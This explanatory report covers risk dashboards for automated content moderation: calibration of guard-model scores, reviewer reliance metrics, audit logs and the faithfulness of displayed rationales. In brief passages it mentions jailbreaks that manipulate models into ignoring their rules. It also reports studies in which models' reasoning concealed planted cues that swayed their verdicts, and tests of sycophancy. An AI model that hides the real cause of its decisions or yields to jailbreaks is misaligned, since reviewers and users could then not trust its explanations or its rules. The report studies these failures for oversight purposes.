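# Risk Dashboards for Automated Content Safety: Do Scores, Rationales and Audit Logs Make Decisions More Trustworthy and Accountable?

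## What a risk dashboard does and how its success can be measured

A risk dashboard is a screen on which a person, the reviewer, checks the decisions of an automated content-safety system and confirms, changes or overrides them. Social platforms use these systems to find posts, videos and accounts that break their rules, and companies that offer AI chatbots use them to filter what users type and what the model answers. The screen usually shows a flag (the system's yes-or-no judgement that an item breaks a policy), a risk score (a number for how likely or how serious the violation is) and a rationale (the displayed reason for the flag, given as a policy category, highlighted words or a few generated sentences).

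The arrangement rests on the assumption that a person who sees the flag, the score and the reason will catch the system's mistakes. Researchers have tested this assumption with several measures, some of which can rank the same two reviewers in opposite order.

### One comment, from classifier to log

Suppose someone comments under a news video, "Somebody ought to take care of him." The sentence could be a threat or an expression of concern for a frail man. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, gives it a score of 0.72 for violent threats. If the platform has calibrated its scores well, about 72 of every 100 comments with that score are violations.

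The system then compares the score with thresholds. In a hypothetical setup, it would immediately remove a comment scoring above 0.95, take no action on one below 0.30, and send anything in between to a person. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes the same logic, in which the system may remove content when a violation is nearly certain and passes less certain cases to review teams.

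With a score of 0.72, the comment joins a review queue. Meta, Facebook's parent company, ranks items in such a queue by severity, virality (how quickly people are sharing the content) and likelihood of a violation, so a possible suicide note with a middling score can be reviewed before near-certain spam. Automation also routes each item to someone with the right language and subject expertise, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*.

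The reviewer opens the comment and sees the flag, the score and the label "violent threat", with the words "take care of" highlighted. The highlighting may or may not match what produced the score; researchers call the degree of match faithfulness. A language model may also have summarised the thread. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys tools of this kind and describes one, LLM-Mod, that checks posts against a community's guidelines. Such models can give inconsistent final verdicts but are good at picking out problematic passages, so they are more useful for showing reviewers where to look than for making the decision.

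In this case the reviewer scrolls up, learns that the man has just left hospital, and overrides the flag. If the reviewer had confirmed the flag, the system would have taken a defensive action. Defensive actions are what a safety system does about an item or account: block, remove, refuse, restrict, warn or escalate. Either way, the system adds an entry to the audit log, a time-ordered record of decisions and actions kept so that others can check them later. A useful entry holds at least the score, the rationale on the screen, the reviewer's decision and the action that followed. If the log is tamper-evident, a later check can detect changes to it, though the design may not prevent them.

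### The cases no reviewer sees

Most enforcement bypasses the dashboard. In the second half of 2025, TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the European Union without human review, according to the trade outlet Global Dating Insights, which cited the company's transparency report. Worldwide, TikTok removed 184,012,576 videos in the first quarter of 2026, IT-Online reported. Automated detection found and took down 178,014,154 of them, or 96.7%, and about six million were removed by other routes.

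Cases with the lowest scores also escape review. If the classifier gives a real threat a score of 0.10 and no user reports it, no reviewer opens it. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, reviewers handle cases that the technology misses or where it needs more input, but someone has to notice a missed case first.

Because the queue contains the cases on which the classifier was unsure, a system that is right 99% of the time overall may be right far less often on the items that reviewers see. A reviewer who judges the flags in the queue by the overall figure will trust them too much. Good decisions in the queue also do not improve the much larger number of removals made outside it.

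The division of labour between people and AI is also changing. In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* announced experiments with more advanced AI in enforcement and said experts would still be in charge of writing policy and designing, training and evaluating the systems. People who evaluate a system need samples and error rates from many decisions, which a screen built for single posts does not provide.

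### The same parts around an AI model

The sequence is nearly the same when the input is a prompt to a chatbot instead of a comment. A guard model, which classifies prompts, responses or posts as safe or unsafe, checks what the user typed. If the prompt passes, the chatbot writes an answer and the guard model checks that too. The defensive action is a refusal or a blocked answer. Kath and colleagues describe Meta's Llama Guard, which checks both prompts and answers and takes the policy as part of its input, so an administrator can add a rule (their example is a ban on any mention of cryptocurrencies) without retraining the model.

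The two kinds of system do differ in when people can review content and in the content itself. A chatbot user expects a reply within seconds, so a person can rarely review the prompt before the chatbot answers. Human review tends to come afterwards, on flagged conversations or accounts. Kath and colleagues report that abuse of chatbots often takes the form of jailbreaks, elaborate prompts that manipulate a model into ignoring its rules, and that classifiers trained on social media comments perform poorly on them. A reviewer's experience with one kind of system may therefore be a poor guide to where the other fails.

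### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The standard terms for how people respond to such systems come from research on autopilots and factory controllers. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the belief-based expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is a behaviour, such as a reviewer accepting a flag. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and in Lee and See's account it depends on the automation's actual capabilities.

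Lee and See describe a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Other factors can intervene at each step. For example, an operator may trust a tool but lack the time to switch it on. *Trust Us*, a paper on a simple model of trust in AI, places perceived risk between the attitude and the intention, so a reviewer whose opinion of the system hasn't changed might accept a spam flag with little scrutiny but stop to check a terrorism flag.

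People can rely on a system they don't trust. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A moderator with a long queue may keep accepting a classifier's flags despite having little trust in it.

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable the system is. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's reliability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

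A person's trust in a system can be right on average and still be of little use. Lee and See therefore add two measures: resolution, or how finely trust varies with a system's capability, and specificity, or whether trust applies to a particular function and moment. If a classifier is excellent on spam but weak on sarcasm, a reviewer with moderate trust in the whole system will check the spam flags too closely and the sarcasm flags too little.

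Lee and See worry that people's trust in a display can depend on things unrelated to the system's capability. They cite a survey of more than 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as fast responses, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. Pilots were also more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A neat rationale with highlighted words could plausibly increase trust in the same way, regardless of the quality of the flag it accompanies. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They accept that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes serve better than a more capable one, if its users can understand when it fails.

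### Two reviewers

An example shows the problem with a company measuring the wrong thing. A system judges 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 80 right. Two reviewers see all 100 outputs and accept or reject each one. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong output always gives the right one.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 78 | 70 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 14 | 4 |
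| Agreement with the system | 92 | 74 |
| Correct final decisions | 84 | 86 |
| Share of wrong outputs accepted | 70% | 20% |
| Share of right outputs rejected | 2.5% | 12.5% |

Reviewer A accepts 78 of the system's right outputs and rejects 6 of its 20 wrong ones, for 84 correct decisions. Reviewer B accepts 70 and rejects 16, for 86. A scores 18 points higher on agreement with the system, even though B makes more correct decisions and catches 10 more of the system's mistakes.

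The fifth row of figures measures overreliance, which is accepting the system's output when it is wrong. The last row measures underreliance, which is rejecting the output when it is right. Reviewer B underrelies more, and if all ten of B's wrong rejections involved real threats, B left ten threats online. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, B does better overall, and B stays ahead as long as wrongly accepting an output does more than four fifths as much harm as wrongly rejecting one.

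Agreement has a deeper defect than favouring A: it can give a random reviewer the same score as a perfect one. A third reviewer who accepts four outputs in five at random would, on average, accept 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. This reviewer would agree with the system 80 times but be correct only 68 times, which is worse than having no reviewer. A perfect reviewer, who accepts the 80 right outputs and rejects the 20 wrong ones, would also agree 80 times.

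Plain accuracy reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. If the system were right in 98 of 100 cases, a person who accepted all its outputs without reading them would be 98% accurate.

A trust questionnaire would not distinguish A from B either. Reviewer A might rate the system highly because it often confirms what A already thinks. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) warns that people can report high trust in a system that agrees with them, with no sign that they can tell its good advice from its bad.

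A's 14 mistakes may also include both commission errors, which are wrong flags accepted despite contrary evidence, and omission errors, which are violations missed because the system did not flag them. Both can come from automation bias, which means relying on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. If a dashboard lists only flagged items, its owner cannot use it to count omission errors.

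### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and following only the correct advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. Eight reported the agreement fraction used above, and eight reported the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to match the AI. Neither fraction shows whether people were right to agree or switch.

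Ten of the studies score final decisions much as the table does, by whether people accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. The objection to this method is that people may agree with the advice by coincidence. Reviewer B accepted 70 correct outputs but might have reached all 70 answers without the system.

To find out, the experimenter needs the person's judgement from before the advice appeared. Another ten studies use such a first judgement and look only at cases where either the person or the AI is initially right and the other is wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was initially wrong switches to the AI's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who was initially right keeps that answer when the AI is wrong. The remaining two studies test whether the AI's influence made the final decision better or worse than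 the first one.

The terms are not yet standardized, so two papers can report "overreliance" and mean different quantities. Raees and Papangelis list a formula for overreliance that counts how often people changed a correct first answer to an incorrect one on the AI's advice, as a share of all initial disagreements. This formula cannot be applied to Reviewer A, who gave no first answer.

All of this is harder in moderation. Twenty of the 22 studies recorded a first judgement, but there is none to record when a reviewer's screen opens with the flag and score already showing. Twenty studies also relied on lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most of the tasks had a fixed correct answer, whereas in moderation the correct answer is disputed. Kath and colleagues, for example, cite a dataset of mostly implicit toxicity on which human annotators agreed only moderately about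 what was harmful. Before a platform can count its 20 wrong outputs, it has to decide who judges them to be wrong. It could, for instance, have several experts label a sample without seeing the flag.

Companies tend to publish figures that are easier to collect. As evidence of its accuracy, TikTok (2026) reported that it reinstated fewer than 5% of the videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025. The worldwide rate for the following quarter was 4.8%, or 8,838,710 videos. This is weak evidence because the rate includes a mistaken removal only if a second review reverses the decision, and it leaves out every violating video that stayed online.

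### Three separate claims

People who recommend risk dashboards may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The first is that reviewers or users trust the system more when they can see a score and a reason. A questionnaire can measure this. The second is that reviewers rely on the system better, accepting more of its right outputs and fewer of its wrong ones. This can be measured from their decisions on cases with known answers. The third is auditability, which means that outsiders can later establish what the system and the reviewer did, and why. This can be tested by having an outsider try to reconstruct a past decision from the record.

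Reliance can get worse as trust rises and improve as trust falls. If a fluent rationale makes every flag more convincing, including the wrong ones, reviewers drift towards Reviewer A's pattern while their trust ratings go up. A team that learns exactly where its classifier fails may trust it less but use it better.

Auditability depends on what the system records, which is separate from how well reviewers decide. A complete, tamper-evident log of Reviewer A's work would show all 14 mistaken acceptances without having prevented any of them. Reviewer B could work just as well on a screen that saves only the final action, but six months later nobody could tell what B had seen. Explanations also have different audiences. *From Black-Box Filters to Agentic Pipelines* (2026), a position paper on video moderation, distinguishes the moderators who oversee automatic publishing from the end users who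 want to know where content came from. An explanation that serves one group may not serve the other.

Accountability means that an actor must explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Even a complete set of logs does not make a platform accountable if no such body reads them.

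## The risk score: what the number means and when it misleads

The earlier example comment's score of 0.72 means a 72% chance of a violation only if the system is well calibrated, and most models researchers have audited are not.

### Where the number comes from

Many guard models are language models that answer a question about a text with one word, "safe" or "unsafe". To choose the word, the model computes a number called a logit for every token (a word or part of a word) that it could write next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how to turn this into a score. One keeps the logits of the two label words, here z₁ for "unsafe" and z₀ for "safe", and rescales them so that the results add up to one:

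p(unsafe) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₀))

If z₁ is 2 points higher than z₀, the score is 0.88. The score measures how probable one word is relative to the other, and irrelevant features of the input can affect it. When Liu and colleagues gave the first Llama Guard only the word "unsafe", the probability of a "safe" verdict was 18%, compared with 76% when they gave it only a blank space.

Other guards score text without generating any words. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents ResponseGuard, which computes a probability of harm directly from its internal representation of the text. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Safety Reconstructed*, instead estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and how likely if it were safe, then compares the two.

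One can also ask a model how sure it is. In *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark for AI moderators, Hu (2026) recorded each model's token probabilities and the confidence from 1 to 10 that the model stated with its verdict. For all six general-purpose models in the main test, the stated confidence was closer than the token probabilities to the model's actual accuracy. The token probabilities more reliably ranked wrong verdicts below right ones. The stated confidence may therefore be better to display, and the token probabilities better for choosing which verdicts a person should check.

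### Probability, severity and confidence

A violation can be probable without being serious. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, explains that the filter blocks content based on probability, not severity. In the guide's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though a developer might consider the second more severe. Google's cloud service scores each type of harm for both probability and severity, according to the company's *Safety and content filters*. A dashboard with a single bar has to drop one of these scores or blend the two, and if it blends them, a probable insult and an improbable bomb threat could both show as 0.6.

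Confidence, a third quantity, is the probability a model assigns to the answer it chose in a yes-or-no task. A comment with a violation score of 0.04 gets the verdict "safe" with 96% confidence, so a "risk" bar would be almost empty while a "confidence" bar would be almost full.

A model can also be unsure for different reasons, which a score of 0.5 alone doesn't distinguish. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) lets models answer that either the evidence or the policy definition was inconclusive. It proposes sending cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and using those with inconclusive definitions to update the policy.

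Even when a risk score is a true probability, it is the probability of violating a particular policy. OpenAI wrote in *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* that the scores were now designed to represent the probability that content violates the relevant policies. A platform with different rules can't read such a score as the chance that a post breaks its own rules. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their audit because one cannot simply interpret those services' scores as probabilities.

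### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts a model's verdicts into bins by confidence. In each bin b, one takes the difference between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were correct, then averages these differences, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

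Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. The following made-up model gives 1,000 verdicts, all in three bins.

| Confidence bin | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 700 | 0.97 | 595 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.084 |

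The last column adds up to 0.109, so the ECE is 10.9%. Liu and colleagues note that researchers typically consider an ECE above 10% poor. This model is overconfident, because its accuracy is below its confidence in every bin.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. If half the items are violations, a model that tosses a coin and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of about zero.

### Temperature scaling

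The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, the temperature T, before computing the score. If T is greater than 1, all scores move towards 0.5. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of items with known answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) calls it the simplest and fastest of the methods it compares and, surprisingly, often the most effective.

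With T = 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82, 0.90 becomes 0.68, and 0.10 becomes 0.32, while 0.50 does not change. Every item stays on the same side of 0.5 and keeps its rank, so the model makes the same mistakes as before, but the dashboard shows lower confidence scores for them.

The decisions do change if the platform acts at another cut-off and does not adjust it. The platform in the earlier example removes comments above 0.95 without review. After scaling, a comment that used to score 0.99 would score 0.82 and go to a person. To keep making the same decisions, the platform would have to lower the cut-off to 0.73.

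### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a system checks 10,000 items, of which 100 are violations. It catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other items. That gives 90 correct flags and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900), so only about 15% of the flags are correct.

The cause is the base rate, the share of violations among all items. If half of the 10,000 items were violations, the same system would produce 4,500 correct flags and 250 false ones, so 95% of its flags would be right. A vendor could truthfully report the 95% figure from a balanced test, while the customer's reviewers find that six flags in seven are false. A long run of false flags may also affect how carefully reviewers read the next one.

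The score's meaning also depends on the base rate. Lek and colleagues turn LLaDA-Guard's comparison into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. Under that assumption, a score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 that the text is unsafe. If only 1% of texts are unsafe, the same score means odds of 1 to 11 (9 × 1/99), or a probability of about 8%. A team can correct for this, but it has to label a sample of its own traffic to estimate the base rate.

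### What Safety-Flag found

Hu assembled Safety-Flag from seven public datasets. They cover harmful question-and-answer pairs (BeaverTails), dangerous prompts and harmless ones that look dangerous (XSTest), everyday moral judgements (Ethics), jailbreaks and other adversarial prompts (WildGuard), a detailed list of harms (Aegis), offensive dialogue (ToxiChat) and implicit hate speech (ToxiGen). Each dataset supplied about 200 items, and every model in the main test judged the same 1,400 or so. Roughly half of the items in each dataset were benign, so a model could not look good by flagging everything.

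These are the results for the six general-purpose models. The last two columns give the error rate on all items and on the half where the model's confidence was highest.

| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE | Best-fitting T | Errors, all items | Errors, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 12.6% | 5.9 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 16.8% | 6.2 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
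| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 19.5% | 8.1 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 19.7% | 5.7 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 12.7% | 2.7 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 36.8% | 9.0 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Llama flags 85% of benign items, including a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. OLMo misses 54% of harmful items, including the statement that "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur.

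All six models are overconfident, since the best temperature for each is well above 1. Temperature scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, though Llama's was still about 12% afterwards. OLMo has nearly the lowest ECE in the table despite missing more than half of the harmful items, so a buyer who compared models on calibration alone might choose it. Llama's ECE is also 3% on harmful items and 73% on benign ones, a difference which the average doesn't show.

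The last two columns show the effect of having people review the half of the items on which the model is least confident. Errors on the remaining half fall by about two thirds for Qwen2.5-32B but by less than a quarter for OLMo, which makes many of its mistakes with high confidence. Handing over a random half would not lower the error rate. However, no large platform can review half of its content. When people review only the least confident fifth, Gemma's error rate on the rest falls from 17.3% to 12.6%, and OLMo's from 32.2% to 29.0%.

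Hu also tested four guard models on six of the datasets, leaving out Ethics because they are not designed to make moral judgements. On average, the general-purpose models flagged 33% of benign items and missed 18% of harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 5% of benign items but missed 35% of harmful ones. ShieldGemma flagged 4% and missed 50%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard (13% flagged, 11% missed) and Aegis (19% and 17%) were more balanced, but both had trained on data that overlaps with the datasets of the same names. The guard models' ECE ranged from 7.6% for Aegis to 17.8% for ShieldGemma, compared with an average of 20.5% for the general-purpose models.

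Under Hu's cost formula, the choice of model depends heavily on the base rate. The formula adds up false alarms and misses, weighted by how common each kind of item is and how serious each kind of error is. If 1% of items are harmful, the formula favors OLMo over Qwen2.5-32B unless a miss is treated as more than about 19 times as serious as a false alarm. It can therefore favor a model that misses most violations, which is worrying when those violations include threats to life.

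The results are a limited guide to current products. The six models have between 7 and 32 billion parameters and are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, while the strongest systems on the market are larger and closed. Hu ran two commercial models for comparison, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-5.4-mini, which missed 25% and 19% of harmful items. The items are in English and have no surrounding conversation. Several datasets deliberately include benign items that look harmful, so false-alarm rates on ordinary traffic are probably lower.

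The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model flags items. Models answered (A) to flag an item and (B) to leave it. When Hu swapped the letters, the share of benign items in the Ethics set that OLMo flagged rose from 3% to 73%. A platform that changes its prompt should measure the error rates again.

### Calibration of other guard models, old and new

Liu and colleagues had earlier tested nine guard models on public datasets. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for judging prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for judging answers (MD-Judge). Several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Jailbreaks made calibration worse. On one set of adversarial prompts, WildGuard classified very well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%.

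Temperature scaling helped less in Liu and colleagues' test than in Hu's. Liu and colleagues fitted T on one dataset, XSTest, and applied it to all the others. Llama Guard 3's average ECE on prompts stayed at 16.1%, and MD-Judge's on answers rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Hu fitted T on half of a pool of items and tested it on the other half, so the two halves were alike. A platform whose users keep changing their behaviour is closer to Liu's test. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which accuracy and calibration got worse as the data shifted.

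Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. Lek and colleagues compared twelve versions of existing guards with LLaDA-Guard, which they developed, on seven datasets. Llama Guard 4 had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.7%, worse than its predecessor's 9.5%, and the largest Qwen3Guard had 13.8%. LLaDA-Guard did best with 8.8%, though its own developers ran the test. ResponseGuard's developers report an ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling, but they used different data.

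ECE figures are hard to compare across papers. Llama Guard 3 has an average ECE of 9.5% in Lek and colleagues' test, 15.5% in Hu's, and, in Liu and colleagues', 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on answers. Calibration depends on the data as much as on the model, so a vendor's ECE is a poor guide to calibration on a customer's traffic.

A harmless answer can also get a high score because the prompt was unsafe. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe answers, paired each with a safe prompt and then an unsafe one, and asked guard models to judge only the answer. With the unsafe prompt, the share of answers that Qwen3Guard called unsafe rose by 42 percentage points. ShieldGemma, which uses separate instructions for prompts and answers, showed no increase. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models' scores also change when a text is paraphrased, especially in smaller models.

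### How thresholds route items

Hive's *Moderation Dashboard*, a commercial product, lets customers set a threshold for each class of content and write rules that act on a post automatically or send it to a review feed. Ordinary moderators work in the feed but cannot open the threshold and rule pages, so they may not know why a post with a given score reached them.

In principle, a calibrated score makes the threshold easy to choose. If a review costs $1 and an uncaught mistake costs $10, a platform should send an item to a person whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10%. This rule fails when the scores are overconfident. In the worked table, the top bin has an average confidence of 97%, which suggests a 3% chance of a mistake, so the system would act on those items without review. Their real error rate is 15%, so all 700 should have gone to a person.

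Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Zefr, tested ways to choose which moderation verdicts from nine language models people should review. In their cost figures, a review cost 64% as much as an uncaught mistake, so it saved money only if the verdict was more likely wrong than right. On a set of text items, accepting every verdict from GPT-4o mini cost $127. The best simple threshold on token probabilities sent 331 items to reviewers and raised the cost to $132. A second model, which they trained to predict mistakes from several signals, sent 148 items and lowered the cost to $38.

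The $38 figure for the second model is too low, because the formula adds the cost of each mistake that slips through and also subtracts the same amount for each one that a reviewer catches. Counting each mistake once gives roughly $120, barely less than the cost with no review. The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every mistake they see. The better evidence for the second model is that it found about as many mistakes with fewer than half the reviews.

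Poor calibration can also send too many items to review. In *UniGuard* (2026), a guard model handled an item itself when its confidence was above a threshold and sent the rest to a person or a stronger model. A version without the calibration training did well on the items it handled, but those were only the easy ones, and it would have sent most items to review.

Guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict can give scores that are too extreme. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* tested one in which 99.8% of scores were practically zero or one, so almost no cases had intermediate scores that could mark them for human review. Bachar and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning inflated confidence. But a reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B was better calibrated in Hu's test, with an expected calibration error of 11% instead of 37%.

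Confidence-based routing misses the mistakes a model makes with high confidence, whatever the threshold. The model in the worked table makes 225 mistakes, 105 of them with confidence above 0.9. If people review everything below 0.9, they see 300 items and can correct at most 120 mistakes. The other 105 never appear on the dashboard, and they include both harmless posts that the system removes and violations that it leaves online. Temperature scaling can't move them ahead of other items in the queue, because it doesn't change the order. To find them, a platform has to check a random sample of high-confidence items or wait for users to appeal or complain.

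## The rationale: how it is produced and whether it reflects the decision

The reviewer in the earlier example saw a label and a highlighted phrase next to the score of 0.72. Systems produce such reasons in several ways, and with most of these methods the displayed reason can differ from what led to the flag.

### Four kinds of rationale for one comment

Take the comment "Somebody ought to take care of him" again, and suppose the system flags it as a violent threat.

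The simplest rationale is a fixed policy paragraph. The classifier outputs the category "violent threats", and the dashboard shows the policy team's text for that category, perhaps "We remove statements that threaten or call for violence against a person." The reviewer learns which rule to apply but not what in the comment triggered the classifier, because every comment in the category gets the same paragraph.

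A dashboard can instead highlight words and tie them to elements of the policy. It might mark "take care of" as the call for violence and "him" as the target. This claim is specific enough to test by checking whether the score depends on those words. Highlights don't show how the system interpreted the words, and they can't point to information outside the comment, such as the news that the man has just left hospital.

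A language model can also write free text before its verdict, such as "'Take care of' is a common euphemism for killing, and 'somebody ought to' invites others to act. Verdict: unsafe." Researchers call this chain-of-thought reasoning. Each token the model writes depends on everything before it, so the text can influence the verdict. But the verdict also depends on the comment itself, so the model might have reached the same verdict whatever it wrote first.

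A rationale that the model writes after its verdict can't have caused that verdict. It may still describe the cause correctly, since the features of the comment that led to the verdict can also shape the rationale. However, the model could write an equally fluent justification for a wrong verdict. A rationale written before the verdict may have identical wording, so a reviewer can't tell from the screen whether the rationale or the verdict came first.

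The way developers train reasoning guards further reduces the difference. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained their guard on reasoning written by a large model, DeepSeek-R1. They gave it the correct label first, and then had to filter out reasoning that mentioned the label. A guard trained this way writes its reasoning before the verdict, but it learned to do so from justifications of a known answer.

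### How researchers test faithfulness

A rationale can be plausible, meaning that it sounds right to a person, without being faithful to how the system reached its verdict. To test faithfulness, researchers change something and see what happens to the verdict or the rationale.

The usual way to test highlighted words is to delete them and score the text again. If "take care of" produced the flag, the score should fall well below 0.72 when the classifier scores only "Somebody ought to him". If the score stays at 0.70, the highlighted phrase contributed little to it.

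When a model writes its reasoning before the verdict, an experimenter can edit the reasoning and let the model continue from there. For example, they might replace "a common euphemism for killing" with "an ordinary phrase for looking after someone". If the verdict is still "unsafe", the original phrase probably didn't determine it.

A third test adds a cue that should not affect the verdict, such as a note that a senior moderator considers the comment a violation. If the note changes the verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" but the rationale discusses only the comment's wording, the rationale has left out the cause. This test works whether the rationale is written before or after the verdict.

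In the best-known early study, Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted biasing cues in prompts and showed that the cues distorted a model's chain of thought without the model acknowledging them, as *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts. That paper repeats the test with newer models trained to reason at length before answering. It reports overall faithfulness of 69.7% when a language model judges whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue, and 82.6% with a different scoring method. An earlier experiment it cites put DeepSeek-R1 at only 39%, but used different questions, cues and scoring, so the higher figures are not good evidence of progress.

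The choice of scoring method matters most for the kind of cue in the example. On hints that test sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with someone's stated opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Both methods ranked the models in the same order, so such tests are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a model leaves out a cause.

In Lek and colleagues' experiment, unsafe prompts led Qwen3Guard to flag harmless answers, much as a planted cue would. A rationale that quoted only the answer would have hidden the reason for those flags.

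### Whether the rationale fits the policy and the verdict

A guard has to apply a written policy, which gives evaluators something further to check. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, propose two tests. Policy grounding asks whether the rationale applies the policy correctly to the content. Decision entailment asks whether the verdict follows from the rationale. A language model acting as judge gives each a score from 1 to 10, and the overall score is a weighted average:

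S = λ × grounding + (1 − λ) × entailment

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much grounding counts.

A rationale that cites the rule against hate speech for the sample comment fails on grounding, because the comment mentions no protected group. Entailment can fail in two ways. In under-enforcement, the guard passes content that its rationale identifies as harmful, as in "This is a veiled call to kill someone. Verdict: safe." In over-enforcement, the guard blocks content even though its rationale gives no reason to, as in "The writer seems worried about a sick man. Verdict: unsafe."

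Wang and colleagues found both failures in a guard they had trained in the ordinary way to write a rationale and then a verdict. Both became rarer when they removed inconsistent examples from the training data, and rarer still when they added a step that strengthens the link between the parts of the network involved in writing the rationale and those involved in the verdict. For the version with 7 billion parameters, the average consistency score on prompts rose from 8.02 before any of this training to 9.39 after it, and the score on answers rose from 8.42 to 9.41.

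These averages do not show how often rationales fail, because an average of 8 could mean small gaps in most rationales or flat contradictions in a minority. The scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the guard. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model averages 8.02 on prompts in one of the paper's tables and 8.39 in another, with identical detection results. That difference is about a quarter of the reported improvement. Wang and colleagues warn that the judge may be biased and call for more human validation.

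Even a perfect score on both tests would not show that the rationale caused the verdict, because the judge sees only text. A guard could flag the sample comment because the video's title contains a politician's name, then write a sensible paragraph about euphemisms, conclude "unsafe", and score 10 for both grounding and entailment. One of the paper's comparisons also suggests that consistency scores can miss this problem. A guard trained with DPO, a common method that teaches a model to prefer some outputs over others, had a higher consistency score on prompts than ConsisGuard (9.65 against 9.36) but detected harm slightly less well. Wang and colleagues conclude that such training can improve surface consistency while doing less to strengthen the internal link between rationale and verdict.

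A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because when a rationale contradicts its verdict, at least one of them is wrong. Wang and colleagues also found lower detection performance in groups of items with lower consistency. A platform could therefore have a person review contradictory cases regardless of their score, which might catch some of the high-confidence mistakes that score thresholds miss.

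### Evidence phrases and the deletion test

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces ARBITER, a guard that combines free text with highlighted words. It writes the best case that a prompt is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe, and then a comparison of the two. For the sample comment, it might write that someone should look after a frail man, then that someone should kill him, and then that the second reading is more likely. The guard then outputs a label and, if the label is "unsafe", a list of exact phrases from the prompt, here probably "take care of".

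Islam and colleagues designed this structure partly in response to the usual training method, in which a teacher model is asked to justify a known label. They think this encourages reasoning in support of a decision already made. ARBITER's base model instead generates its own training examples from the prompt alone, without access to the label.

To test the phrases, Islam and colleagues deleted them from the prompt and ran the guard again. They measured the average fall in the probability of "unsafe", a quantity called comprehensiveness:

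comprehensiveness = (1/N) × Σ (p before deletion − p after deletion)

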